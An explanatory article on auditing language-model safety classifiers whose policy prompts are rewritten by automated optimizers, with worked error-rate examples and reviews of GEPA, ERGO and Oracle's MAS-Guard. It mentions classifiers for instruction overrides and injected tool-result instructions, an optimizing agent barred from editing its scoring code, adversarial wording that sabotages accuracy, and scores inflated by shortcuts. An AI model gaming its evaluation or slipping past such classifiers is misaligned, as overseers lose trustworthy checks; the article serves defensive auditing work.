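# Auditing safety classifiers whose decision rules are rewritten by automated optimization

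## Safety classifiers that take their rules as text

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input, an output or an action as allowed or violating, so that other software can block it or send it to a person for review. Companies that run chatbots, AI agents and social platforms use them to enforce their content rules. Many of the newer classifiers are language models that read their rules as plain text each time they label something. A person or a prompt optimizer can edit that text. A prompt optimizer is software that proposes new wordings, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. It can raise the score without anyone deciding what the new wording should block. Auditing the result means checking the rewritten rules and the resulting verdicts against the policy that people approved.

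### Where a classifier sits

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the classifier's task as a function, (y, c) = G(S, x), where S is a set of safety policies, x is the content under review, y is the verdict (safe or unsafe) and c is the policy that x violates, if any. The content can be a user's message alone or the message with the main model's reply. An unsafe message gets a standard refusal. If the reply is unsafe, the main model writes another one and the classifier checks that too.

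Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, points out that a check on the incoming message can run alongside the main request and add no visible delay, while a check on the reply may force the operator to hold text back until the verdict arrives. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared placements on 1,250 test conversations and a public set of chatbot prompts. Among setups that blocked whatever the filter flagged, checking only the reply gave users the most useful answers, probably because the main model already dealt safely with many prompts that an input filter would have blocked. Checking both the message and the reply let fewer harmful replies through.

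An AI agent can send email or run code before it finishes its reply, so checking the finished reply may be too late. An operator who wants to stop the action needs a classifier that checks the tool call before it runs.

### Rules in the weights and rules in a prompt

Older classifiers store their rules in their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and training fits the model to the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. To change the policy, a company had to collect new examples of violations and retrain the classifier, which Fortune (2025) described as slow and potentially expensive.

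The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for download in October 2025, take a policy written by the developer along with the content to classify under it, and return a verdict with written reasoning. A games forum can supply a rule about discussing cheats, and a review site can supply one about fake reviews, without training the model further. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this arrangement in the title of their paper, *Policy-as-Prompt*.

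Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories as part of its input, but Li and colleagues class it as a fixed-taxonomy model because it was trained on only one list. They warn that such models may fail to interpret an unfamiliar list correctly, and they trained their own on 19 lists containing 167 policies to avoid this. So an auditor who finds rules in a classifier's prompt cannot yet assume that its verdicts depend on them.

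### One policy, two texts

The written policy is the text that sets out what the classifier should block and allow, as approved by people with authority over it. The classifier prompt is the text the classifier reads when it decides. The two differ almost from the start. For instance, Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that places the developer's policy in the system message (the slot for standing instructions). The wrapper then appends a short, harmless instruction, which the policy team didn't write, to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

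An invented example shows how a more serious gap can open. A discussion forum has this written policy on harassment:

> Remove messages that threaten or degrade another person. Harsh criticism of what someone has said or done in public is allowed.

An engineer turns it into a classifier prompt:

> You review forum messages. Answer VIOLATION if the message threatens or degrades another person. Answer SAFE if it criticises, however harshly, what someone said or did in public. If both apply, answer VIOLATION.

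The last sentence settles a conflict that the written policy leaves open, so the engineer has already made a small policy decision. Then some users discover that veiled threats get through. To catch them, someone (or an optimizer) adds one sentence: "Also answer VIOLATION if the message imagines or wishes for something bad happening to a named person." A classifier that follows the text literally would now give these verdicts:

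| Message | Written policy | Prompt before the edit | Prompt after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know where you park, Sam. Watch yourself." | Remove | VIOLATION | VIOLATION |
| "Shame if your brakes failed tomorrow, Sam." | Remove | SAFE | VIOLATION |
| "Councillor Reyes's budget is a disgrace." | Allow | SAFE | SAFE |
| "I hope Councillor Reyes loses the seat over this vote." | Allow | SAFE | VIOLATION |

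After the edit, the classifier handles the second message correctly but wrongly flags the fourth. It now treats ordinary political speech on the forum as a violation, even though the written policy has not changed. If the labelled examples include many veiled threats but nothing about elections, the measured score will rise despite this new error.

For this reason, Palla and colleagues treat the prompt as distinct from the policy, and they acknowledge that checking whether the prompt matches the policy is hard. Reading the prompt is not enough, because small changes in format or phrasing can change the classifier's decisions without changing the prompt's meaning. In practice, people compare the classifier's decisions with labels from human experts, which requires quantitative measures.

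### Counting the errors

Suppose the forum tests its prompt on 1,000 labelled messages, 200 of them violating and 800 permitted:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Violating (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Permitted (800) | 40 | 760 |

The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of permitted items that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of permitted items that pass, here (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5%.

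F1 combines TPR with precision, the share of flags that are right, which here is 180/220, or about 82%. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that a low value of either one pulls down. In counts, F1 is twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags and all the errors, which gives 360/(360 + 40 + 20) = 0.86.

A fifth of these test messages were violating. On a live forum that share, known as the base rate, might be one in a thousand. Out of a million messages, the same classifier would then catch 900 of the 1,000 violating ones and wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 permitted ones, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be correct. F1 would fall from 0.86 to 0.03, but balanced accuracy would stay at 92.5% because it averages the classifier's accuracy on violating messages and on permitted ones, and neither has changed.

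Now let an optimizer produce two rewrites of the prompt, and run each on the same million messages:

| Prompt | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Violating messages caught | Permitted messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Rewrite A | 94.5% | 5% | 94.75% | 945 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Rewrite B | 90% | 0.5% | 94.75% | 900 | 4,995 | 15.3% |

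The two rewrites have the same balanced accuracy, but Rewrite A catches 45 more violating messages, while Rewrite B wrongly flags about 45,000 fewer people's messages. Choosing between them is a policy decision, and an operator who gives the optimizer a single score makes that decision without noticing.

One example of the benefit of fewer false flags comes from a trained image classifier, though it has no written prompt. OpenAI estimated that its new detector for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the old tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right.

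*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 downloadable classifiers on 79,331 samples, treats recall, rather than FPR, as the critical metric because of the risk from missed harmful content. That is surely right for the gravest harms, where an operator may accept thousands of false flags if people review them. But the benchmark's samples come from datasets about violence, hate, self-harm and similar subjects, so they give little indication of how much everyday traffic a high-recall classifier would stop. Hu and colleagues caution that their own results do not estimate production rates either, because they deliberately overrepresented harmful material in their 1,250 conversations.

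An overall TPR can also hide poor performance on one group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the same OpenAI image detector correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They could see this gap only because OpenAI published the breakdown. The overall TPR of a prompt-based text classifier could hide a similar gap between languages or kinds of harassment.

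### What the makers of gpt-oss-safeguard report

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if its verdict matches the reference label under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 47%. On two public test sets, where the question is simpler, both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached F1 scores of roughly 79% to 83%.

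OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text. It also says that the reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to all the content on a platform. Internally, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content for the slower check, which sometimes runs in the background. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

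According to the report, the model's written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was supposed to apply. For an auditor, a sensible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used the rules in its prompt. The report also covers a test in which a user's message tries to make the model print a phrase that its system message forbids. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it derives from. OpenAI ran its safety tests in a chat setting, which is not the intended use, but the result is still relevant because a moderation classifier also reads text from people who want to fool it.

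Newer models have eased the speed problem. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the moderation company Musubi, reads a custom policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories in a single pass, fast enough for live chat, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). It is fast because it doesn't generate a written answer, so auditors have no reasoning to inspect.

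### Why operators automate the rewriting

The main argument for policy-as-prompt is speed. New attacks turn up within days of a launch, and a team can respond faster by editing a paragraph than by gathering examples and retraining. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production, and it says Safety Reasoner makes these updates faster than retraining would. It recommends the approach for harms that are still evolving, for highly nuanced subjects and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. Palla and colleagues add that the approach removes the need for large annotation projects and gives finer control over enforcement.

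Prompts are easy to edit but hard to edit well by hand. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a release of ready-made policies in prompt form, even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI says this leads to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly broad filtering. Nobody can reliably predict how a given sentence will affect a language model's output, so prompt writers proceed by trial and error. Once labelled examples exist, software can run the trials unattended for the price of the model calls. Hu and colleagues used an optimizer for a related task, tuning prompts that told a model how to rewrite flagged replies rather than how to classify them, with 960 scoring calls per prompt.

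### The governance objections

Critics doubt that written rules control a system's behaviour as much as they seem to. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system-level instructions, the standing text that developers give to language models. Most of the papers are not about safety classifiers. They disagree on whether such instructions produce stable behaviour, and the review warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt reads as though it follows a principle but the system's behaviour does not. Some of the papers report that machine-written prompts drift from their intended meaning or are hard for people to interpret. The review also finds a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code has developers show evaluators the system prompt, but does not require version numbers, change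 logs or a fresh evaluation when the prompt changes. If an optimizer rewrites the prompt every week, the disclosed version will soon be out of date.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same first author, discusses the people who interpret and apply the rules. Policy specialists, moderators and community members used to work out what a rule meant by arguing over hard cases. Policy-as-prompt compresses the outcome into one text addressed to a machine, and moderators who stop applying the rules lose the expertise to improve them. The paper also notes that an operator's rules usually rank below instructions from the model's maker, so a rule that looks firm is only one of several instructions the model receives. This objection is weaker when an operator runs a downloaded model and controls the whole prompt.

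The paper concludes that AI should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. Taken literally, this would rule out automatic blocking of chatbot replies and tool calls, which people could not review fast enough. The conclusion is much harder to dismiss if it is read as requiring an appeals process and a person responsible for every rule.

Palla and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach but raise two concerns. Policy writers may come to favour rules that a language model applies easily over rules that suit the community. After a bad decision, it can also be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or some interaction of the two. An optimizer adds another possible source of error, since a sentence in the prompt may have no human author who could explain its purpose.

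### Four questions for the audit

An auditor who receives a rewritten classifier prompt, such as the forum's, has four questions to answer:

1. Can people read the rules? A policy specialist should be able to work out from the prompt what the forum now blocks.
2. Do verdicts hold still? A message that passes at noon should pass a minute later, and a rewording that leaves the meaning alone should not change its fate.
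3. Do they match the written policy? People who want Councillor Reyes voted out should still be able to post that.
4. Do they hold on new cases? The prompt should catch next month's veiled threats, in phrasings that nobody had collected when the optimizer ran.

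## How an optimizer rewrites the rules

Suppose the forum's team gives a prompt optimizer the job of catching veiled threats. Many current optimizers work in a loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of labelled messages.
2. Collect the messages where the verdict and the label disagree.
3. Show a language model the prompt and those errors, and ask what in the prompt caused them.
4. Ask for a new version that fixes the problem.
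5. Score the new version on labelled examples.
6. Keep it or discard it, and start again.

Step 2 would find the remark about Sam's brakes. In step 3, the model might write that the prompt covers threats but not wishes of harm, and in step 4 it might add the sentence that also flags people who want Councillor Reyes voted out. The labelled examples in step 5 are the validation set. If none of them mentions an election, step 6 keeps the sentence. A careful team also keeps a held-out test set for a final measurement, made up of labelled examples that neither the optimizer nor the people steering it have used.

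The written policy does not appear in any of these six steps. Unless somebody adds it to the instructions in step 3 or 4, the optimizer uses only the old prompt and the labels.

### Earlier optimizers

The simplest method skips steps 2 and 3. In the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a model guesses instructions from a few solved examples, and software scores the guesses and keeps the best. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) added the study of errors. Its optimizer, ProTeGi, runs a prompt on 64 examples and passes the mistakes to a model four at a time. For each group of four, the model writes four criticisms of the prompt, then one edit per criticism and two paraphrases of each edit, for a total of 12 candidate prompts. ProTeGi randomly keeps eight candidates per parent prompt, scores them on small samples, and carries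 the best four prompts into the next round. Carrying several prompts from round to round is called beam search.

Safety classification was among the first uses of automated prompt optimization. Two of ProTeGi's four test tasks were detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) in 452 messages and detecting hate speech in Ethos, a set of 997 online comments. Across all four tasks, the optimized prompts beat the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% on test samples of 150 items.

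*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, a method that gives a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, plus a few examples of the task, and has it write new prompts meant to score higher. The model isn't asked to criticize the earlier prompts first, so a rule added this way comes with no stated reason.

DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, searches over worked examples as well as instructions. Its MIPROv2 optimizer uses the scores of earlier combinations to choose which one to try next. The search can return a prompt that keeps the old instruction but has new examples. An auditor who compares only the instructions would miss this change, though it may shift verdicts as much as a new instruction would.

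### GEPA: reflection and a varied pool

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits the labelled data into a set to learn from and a validation set. In each round, it takes a prompt from a pool of candidates, runs it on a small batch and records the trace, meaning the inputs, the model's written reasoning and its outputs. A feedback function then returns a score and, where possible, some text, such as the criteria an answer failed or a human grader's explanation. For a safety classifier, that text could be a moderator's note citing the written policy, which would allow the policy to influence the optimization.

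A second model call reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA runs the revision on the same small batch and keeps it only if it scores higher than the prompt it was based on. GEPA adds each revision it keeps to the pool, records its ancestry, and scores it on every validation item.

The choice of the next parent is less obvious. An optimizer that always improves its best prompt tends to get stuck, because one early success blocks every other line of attack. GEPA therefore finds the top-scoring candidates for each validation item separately. It removes any candidate that another one matches on every item and beats on at least one. The survivors form the Pareto set, and GEPA picks the next parent from it at random, favouring candidates that lead on more items. On the forum's four messages it would work like this:

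| Message | Original prompt | Prompt with the added sentence | Prompt that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know where you park, Sam. Watch yourself." | Right | Right | Right |
| "Shame if your brakes failed tomorrow, Sam." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Councillor Reyes's budget is a disgrace." | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "I hope Councillor Reyes loses the seat over this vote." | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

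The optimizer drops the prompt that flags everything, because the one with the added sentence does at least as well on all four messages and better on the third. The two remaining prompts each have the top score on three messages, so they are equally likely to become the next parent. A later revision may get all four right.

On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the best candidate raised it by 6.1, and a beam search like ProTeGi's raised it by 5.1. But GEPA keeps a variety of candidates only until the end of the run, when it returns the one with the best validation average. If the forum's validation set had three veiled threats for every message about an election, GEPA would return the prompt with the added sentence.

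With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score across six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. The tasks include competition mathematics, multi-step search and protecting private data in requests to an outside model, but none requires classifying something as allowed or violating.

The prompts also get longer. For one search task, GEPA turned a one-line prompt into a page of purposes, lessons and strategies, including a sample query about "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", presumably left over from a training question. Most of the page is easy to follow, but it is less clear how much of it the model needs.

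Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search's objective, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics problems without contradicting the task. The winning prompt kept the task description and answer format but added trivia about honey and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The search can therefore find wording that changes a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the content of its instructions, and the score does not distinguish such wording from a sensible rule.

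### ERGO: from one error to a rule

*From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces ERGO (Error-Guided Optimization), an optimizer for text classification. ERGO starts with a one-line prompt that lists the permitted labels, and splits about 200 training examples into batches of 20. After each batch, a model receives the classifier's correct and incorrect verdicts, identifies which labels the classifier confuses, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt, including the instruction, examples and guidelines. The correct verdicts are included to keep new rules from applying too broadly and breaking cases that already worked.

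ERGO starts each batch from the newest prompt, even if that prompt scored lower than the one before it. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest accuracy on the validation set, choosing the newer one in a tie. The published instructions to the rewriting model forbid it to change the output format or the labels, but they don't stop it from changing what a label means.

The TREC dataset sorts questions into six types, including "entities", "locations" and "human beings". The people who labelled it put questions about companies, schools and bands under "human beings", which the name doesn't suggest. In the third round of one run, the classifier put "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?" under "entities". The rewriting model's explanation was that the classifier treated companies as things rather than as human organizations. It added a rule sending questions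 of the form "What company", "What band" or "What team" to "human beings". The rule was prompted by a single error, but it corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions.

ERGO was more accurate on "human beings" than a prompt that simply contained 20 varied examples (95.4% against 89.9%). It was less accurate on "locations" (82.2% against 85.5%) and "abbreviation" (86.7% against 91.1%).

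The TREC rule is correct according to the labels, but an auditor who knew only the category's name would probably report it as a mistake. A safety classifier could pick up its moderators' unwritten habits in the same way, which would change what it blocks without anyone having decided on the change.

In the Ethos hate-speech data, ERGO's rules are closer to real policy. After a first batch with nine mistakes, ERGO wrote that hate speech requires both identity-based targeting and either dehumanization or threats, and accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8%. After the second batch, it added that dismissing a condition in abstract terms does not target the people who have it. After the third, which had four errors, it added that economic status and occupation are not protected characteristics, and accuracy reached 88.6%. A policy team would normally debate whether occupation deserves protection before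 writing such a rule.

The finished prompt does not flag a comment about putting politicians and the police into wood chippers, because the comment names no protected group. This matches the Ethos label, but a forum that also removes threats would need another rule to catch the comment. The prompt also misses some gendered slurs that GEPA's looser definition catches, because ERGO had learned to distinguish profanity from hate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rules capture the Ethos labelling criterion and that other hate-speech datasets may need different rules.

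### How much the rewriting gains

Cui and colleagues compared six methods on eight classification datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier and five runs per method. These are the test accuracies in percent for three of the datasets and for the average of all eight:

| Method | TREC | Ethos | 20Newsgroups | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random examples, no optimizer | 87.8 | 85.6 | 69.9 | 85.6 |
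| 20 varied examples, no optimizer | 89.3 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| APE | 86.8 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| DSPy | 84.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 85.7 |
| GEPA | 85.3 | 87.0 | 68.7 | 85.4 |
| ERGO | 90.0 | 88.1 | 66.8 | 85.6 |

Every method except APE has nearly the same average, and two of the methods involve no optimization. ERGO does well on datasets like TREC, where many errors come from one hidden distinction, but badly on 20Newsgroups, where 20 overlapping topics produce scattered errors that no single rule can fix. In a separate comparison, ERGO averaged 84.7% and ProTeGi 83.5%, and ProTeGi used nearly eight times as many model calls.

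On Ethos, the dataset closest to a safety classifier's job, DSPy, GEPA and ERGO beat the 20 examples by between 1.4 and 3 points. ERGO's gain over the bare one-line prompt, which scored 63.4%, is about 24 points. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, so an auditor needs to know which baseline the optimized prompt was compared with.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result, in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimization methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku. Of the 72 resulting prompts, 49% scored below the plain prompt without examples, and the failure rate was higher on Amazon's Nova Lite. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps only where the task rewards an output format that the model can produce but does not use by default. They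 propose a ten-minute test to check for this potential gain before paying for a full run.

The coin-flip figure comes from systems that chain several model calls together, whereas a safety classifier is often a single call. *MAS-PromptBench*, a multi-agent benchmark, suggests that this difference matters. GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, but its effects on multi-agent systems ranged from large gains to severe losses. The coin-flip figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a single-call classifier.

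Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested which part of the loop produces the gains by reducing it to something like APE, with no reflection and no evolving pool. On GPT-4.1 mini, this control matched GEPA's average over six tasks with 55% fewer scoring runs. That average comes from a single run per task, and the results varied by task. GEPA was six points better on multi-step search, while the control was stronger on tasks that depend on following instructions exactly. Chen also removed the learning step from a more elaborate optimizer, and accuracy on a group of text-classification tasks barely changed (77.1% without the step, 76.7% with it).

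Together, these studies suggest that having a model rewrite a prompt helps most when the labels follow a convention the classifier would not guess. Written policies contain many such conventions, and the people who label under them add their own through habit. This makes safety classifiers a promising use for optimizers, but it is also why the new rules need checking.

### A guardrail built this way

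In Oracle's *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), the loop rewrote prompts for actual safety classifiers. The system protects AI agents with three classifiers, all running on the open model Gemma-4-26B. One looks for users' attempts to override the agent's instructions, another for instructions hidden in tool results, and the third for actions the user never asked for.

An AI agent rewrites the rules, following a specification file that sets out the objective, the development data, the evaluation commands and the parts the agent may change. In each round, the agent reads the current prompt and the metrics and failures from earlier attempts, forms a hypothesis about a weakness, edits the prompt and runs the evaluation. It then accepts or rejects the edit under the stated criteria and saves the outcome for the next round. The agent cannot alter the code that computes the score,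 because that would be the easiest way to improve its results.

The development data were 2,200 samples from five public datasets, separate from the six benchmarks in the final evaluation. The objective was to maximize balanced accuracy while keeping the FPR at or below 1%. This limit would rule out the forum's Rewrite A, which has an FPR of 5%, and allow Rewrite B, which has an FPR of 0.5%. On the forum's million messages, an FPR of exactly 1% would still mean 9,990 wrongly flagged messages, so an operator with that much traffic might want a tighter limit.

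A rate this low is hard to measure on so few examples. Even if all 2,200 samples had been permitted items for a single classifier, the limit would have allowed only 22 errors. A few unusual examples can determine whether a candidate passes, and picking the best of many candidates also inflates the selected candidate's score.

MAS-Guard cut the rate of successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on which of three models powered the protected agents, without a material loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Those figures are for the whole system, which also checks messages between agents against a description of each agent's role. In a test of the system's parts, attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time with the three classifiers alone and 4.8% with the full system. Neither result shows how much the optimizer improved on the original prompts.

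Oracle publishes only summaries of the prompts, to make evasion harder, though it is exploring confidential access to the full prompts for qualified researchers. According to the summaries, all three classifiers allow an item when they are uncertain. That default fits a false positive rate limit of 1%, but an operator who worries more about missed attacks than interruptions might want the opposite. A reader cannot tell from the summaries whether a person or the optimizing agent chose the default.

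Kachuee and colleagues had the false positives and false negatives examined as well as the totals, to separate real improvements from edits that only move errors from one category to the other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports such trade-offs in a test of nine prompts for a classifier of cyber misuse, the original and eight written by hand. None of the eight beat the original on both false positives and false negatives. The results lay roughly along a straight line, so rewording mostly traded one kind of error for the other. A new prompt that catches more attacks may therefore just be stricter, although nine prompts is a small sample and an automated optimizer might have found a better one.

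A high score can also come from a shortcut. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) used a similar loop outside safety, to tune a prompt for rating quotations from cognitive science. The score rewarded agreement between raters and reached 0.81 on held-out data. Inspection showed that the models agreed because they gave most quotations the midpoint of a band and hardly used the finer scale. The researchers then accepted an edit only if it also passed four diagnostic checks, each measured against the current best prompt. Step 6 of a classifier's loop could include similar conditions, such as rejecting any candidate that flags more election messages than the last one did.

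### Choosing from a fixed menu

An operator can avoid unexpected wording by letting the software choose only among sentences that people have written. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried this with four safety instructions for a chatbot, each either on or off, and three settings for a trained filter that reads the chatbot's replies. This is only a related case, because the instructions steer the chatbot and not the filter. Abdulkadir first tested all 48 combinations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

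A standard tuning program, Optuna, then searched the same settings. It ran 24 trials with 30 prompts each, and Abdulkadir retested its top five on the full sets. This took 1,470 prompt runs instead of the full grid's 7,200 and found settings about as good as the grid's best. The best settings were not very good. Malware requests succeeded 48% of the time without any guardrail, and most combinations reduced that little or not at all. The measured success rate for jailbreaks fell from 98% to about 90%.

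The jailbreak figure may be an artefact of using the same filter model to block replies and to judge whether an attack succeeded. The model reads the user's message together with the reply. In the "mild" setting, it replaces the reply with a standard refusal if it estimates the risk at 0.5 or more. Abdulkadir does not specify the judge's cut-off, but if it is also 0.5, every reply that would have counted as a success has already been replaced by a refusal. The remaining 90% would then be refusals that the model rates as harmful because of the attack that precedes them.

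The labels are also misleading. The "strict" setting blocks only when the risk is 0.8 or higher, so it blocks less than the "mild" one. Even with so few settings, an auditor has to check the thresholds and not just the names.

### Letting a model draft the policy

The designs so far all start from a prompt or a set of sentences that people wrote. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short definition of the subject and has a model write the policy. The model proposes web searches, turns the results into rules, merges duplicates and arranges the rules in sections. It then looks for gaps and searches again. When sources conflict, it gives priority to rules with support from several sources or from better ones. The method doesn't use a validation score to guide individual rules, so it drafts a policy rather than optimizing one in the sense of the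 loop above.

Wu and colleagues used the drafts as classifier prompts for small models and tested them on OpenAI's public moderation data in five areas, including harassment and self-harm. The drafts raised average F1 over the short definition alone, from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B.

A harder test used a real advertising policy by human experts. Wu and colleagues replaced one section at a time with a machine draft, and measured how well a model then classified advertisements in that area. These are the F1 scores for a single verdict per advertisement:

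| Section | Section removed | Machine draft | Experts' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentative | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Finance claims | 0.500 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative | 0.793 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

The draft nearly matches the experts on exploitative advertisements but falls far short on finance claims, which depend on the company's own compliance language and on details of disclaimers. A web search cannot find rules that a company has never published. A draft can look equally complete in both sections, and without the experts' version nobody would know which one to distrust. An operator who adopts such a draft also has no earlier written policy to compare it with, so a person with authority has to approve the rules.

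### What each design leaves on file

An auditor usually arrives after the run has ended and depends on what the software saved. The published designs differ a good deal in this respect:

| Design | Available record | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Each accepted prompt, its parent and its score on every validation item | The rejected proposals, which never enter the pool |
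| ERGO | Every candidate prompt with its validation score, and a written critique for each rewrite | A reason for each changed sentence, since the model rewrites the whole prompt at once |
| MAS-Guard | The configuration, metrics, failure analysis and decision for each candidate, including rejected ones | For outsiders, the prompts themselves |
| Auto-tuning | The sentences on the menu and the results for all 48 settings | An independent judge of the results |
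| Policy drafting | The rules by section, and the web pages behind them if the operator stores these | An approved policy to compare with the draft |

MAS-Guard's history is the most useful of these to an auditor with inside access. It includes the rejected candidates, which show what the optimizer tried and how often, and anyone judging the winning score needs to know that. GEPA's item-by-item scores are also valuable because they show which examples a new version handles better or worse than the previous one.

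An optimizer's written diagnoses of errors are less trustworthy than they seem. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an optimizer wrong answers labeled as correct, so its explanations of the errors rested on false information. On science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, the resulting prompts did not score significantly worse than prompts optimized with the true answers. Melcer and colleagues think that optimizers mostly improve general features of a prompt, such as the answer format or an instruction to reason step by step, and seldom learn from a particular question. They ran only five trials of each setup that included a validation step, so they could have missed a moderate effect in those setups.

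ERGO's TREC rule is an exception, and the evidence for it does not depend on the model's explanation. The rule assigns companies and other organizations to one category, and accuracy improved most in that category. For a safety classifier, an auditor can similarly check whether the verdicts that changed were on cases the new sentence covers.

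## Why a better validation score can be noise

An optimizer that scores 30 candidate prompts on the same 200 messages will probably show an improvement even if none of the 30 is better than the old prompt. Each candidate gets a few messages right that the old prompt got wrong, and a few wrong that it got right. The balance between the two would be different on another 200 messages. The optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest score on these 200, so that score is partly luck and tends to overstate how well the candidate will do on new messages. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

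There is a simple approximation for its size. For each message, subtract the old prompt's score from the candidate's. The difference is +1 if only the candidate was right, −1 if only the old prompt was, and 0 otherwise. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences, n the number of messages and k the number of candidates. If no candidate is truly better, the winner's expected apparent gain is about

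(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

The first factor is the standard error of one candidate's measured gain. The second is roughly how many standard errors above zero the luckiest of k candidates will score. Suppose the forum's team has n = 200, k = 30 and σ = 0.3, so a typical candidate changes whether about 18 of the 200 messages are classified correctly. The first factor is then 2.1 points and the second is 2.6, so their product, the apparent gain, is about 5.5 points, or 11 messages.

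Scoring on 800 messages instead of 200 would halve this figure to 2.8 points. The number of candidates matters less, since even 300 would raise the figure only to 7.2 points.

### How far to trust the approximation

The formula assumes that the noise is close to normal and that the candidates' errors are independent, and it is accurate only when k is very large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the formula puts the best of four candidates 1.67 standard errors above zero, when the correct figure is 1.03. For 30 candidates the correct figure is 2.04, which lowers the forum's apparent gain from 5.5 points to 4.3.

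The noise in the candidates' measured gains isn't independent, because every candidate is compared with the same old prompt on the same messages. If the old prompt scored low by chance on those messages, every candidate's gain rises by the same amount, which doesn't help any one of them win. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that only 44% to 60% of the noise variance was specific to each candidate. If half of the forum's noise variance is specific to each candidate, the expected gain from chance alone falls to about 3 points, though chance could still occasionally produce a gain of 5.5.

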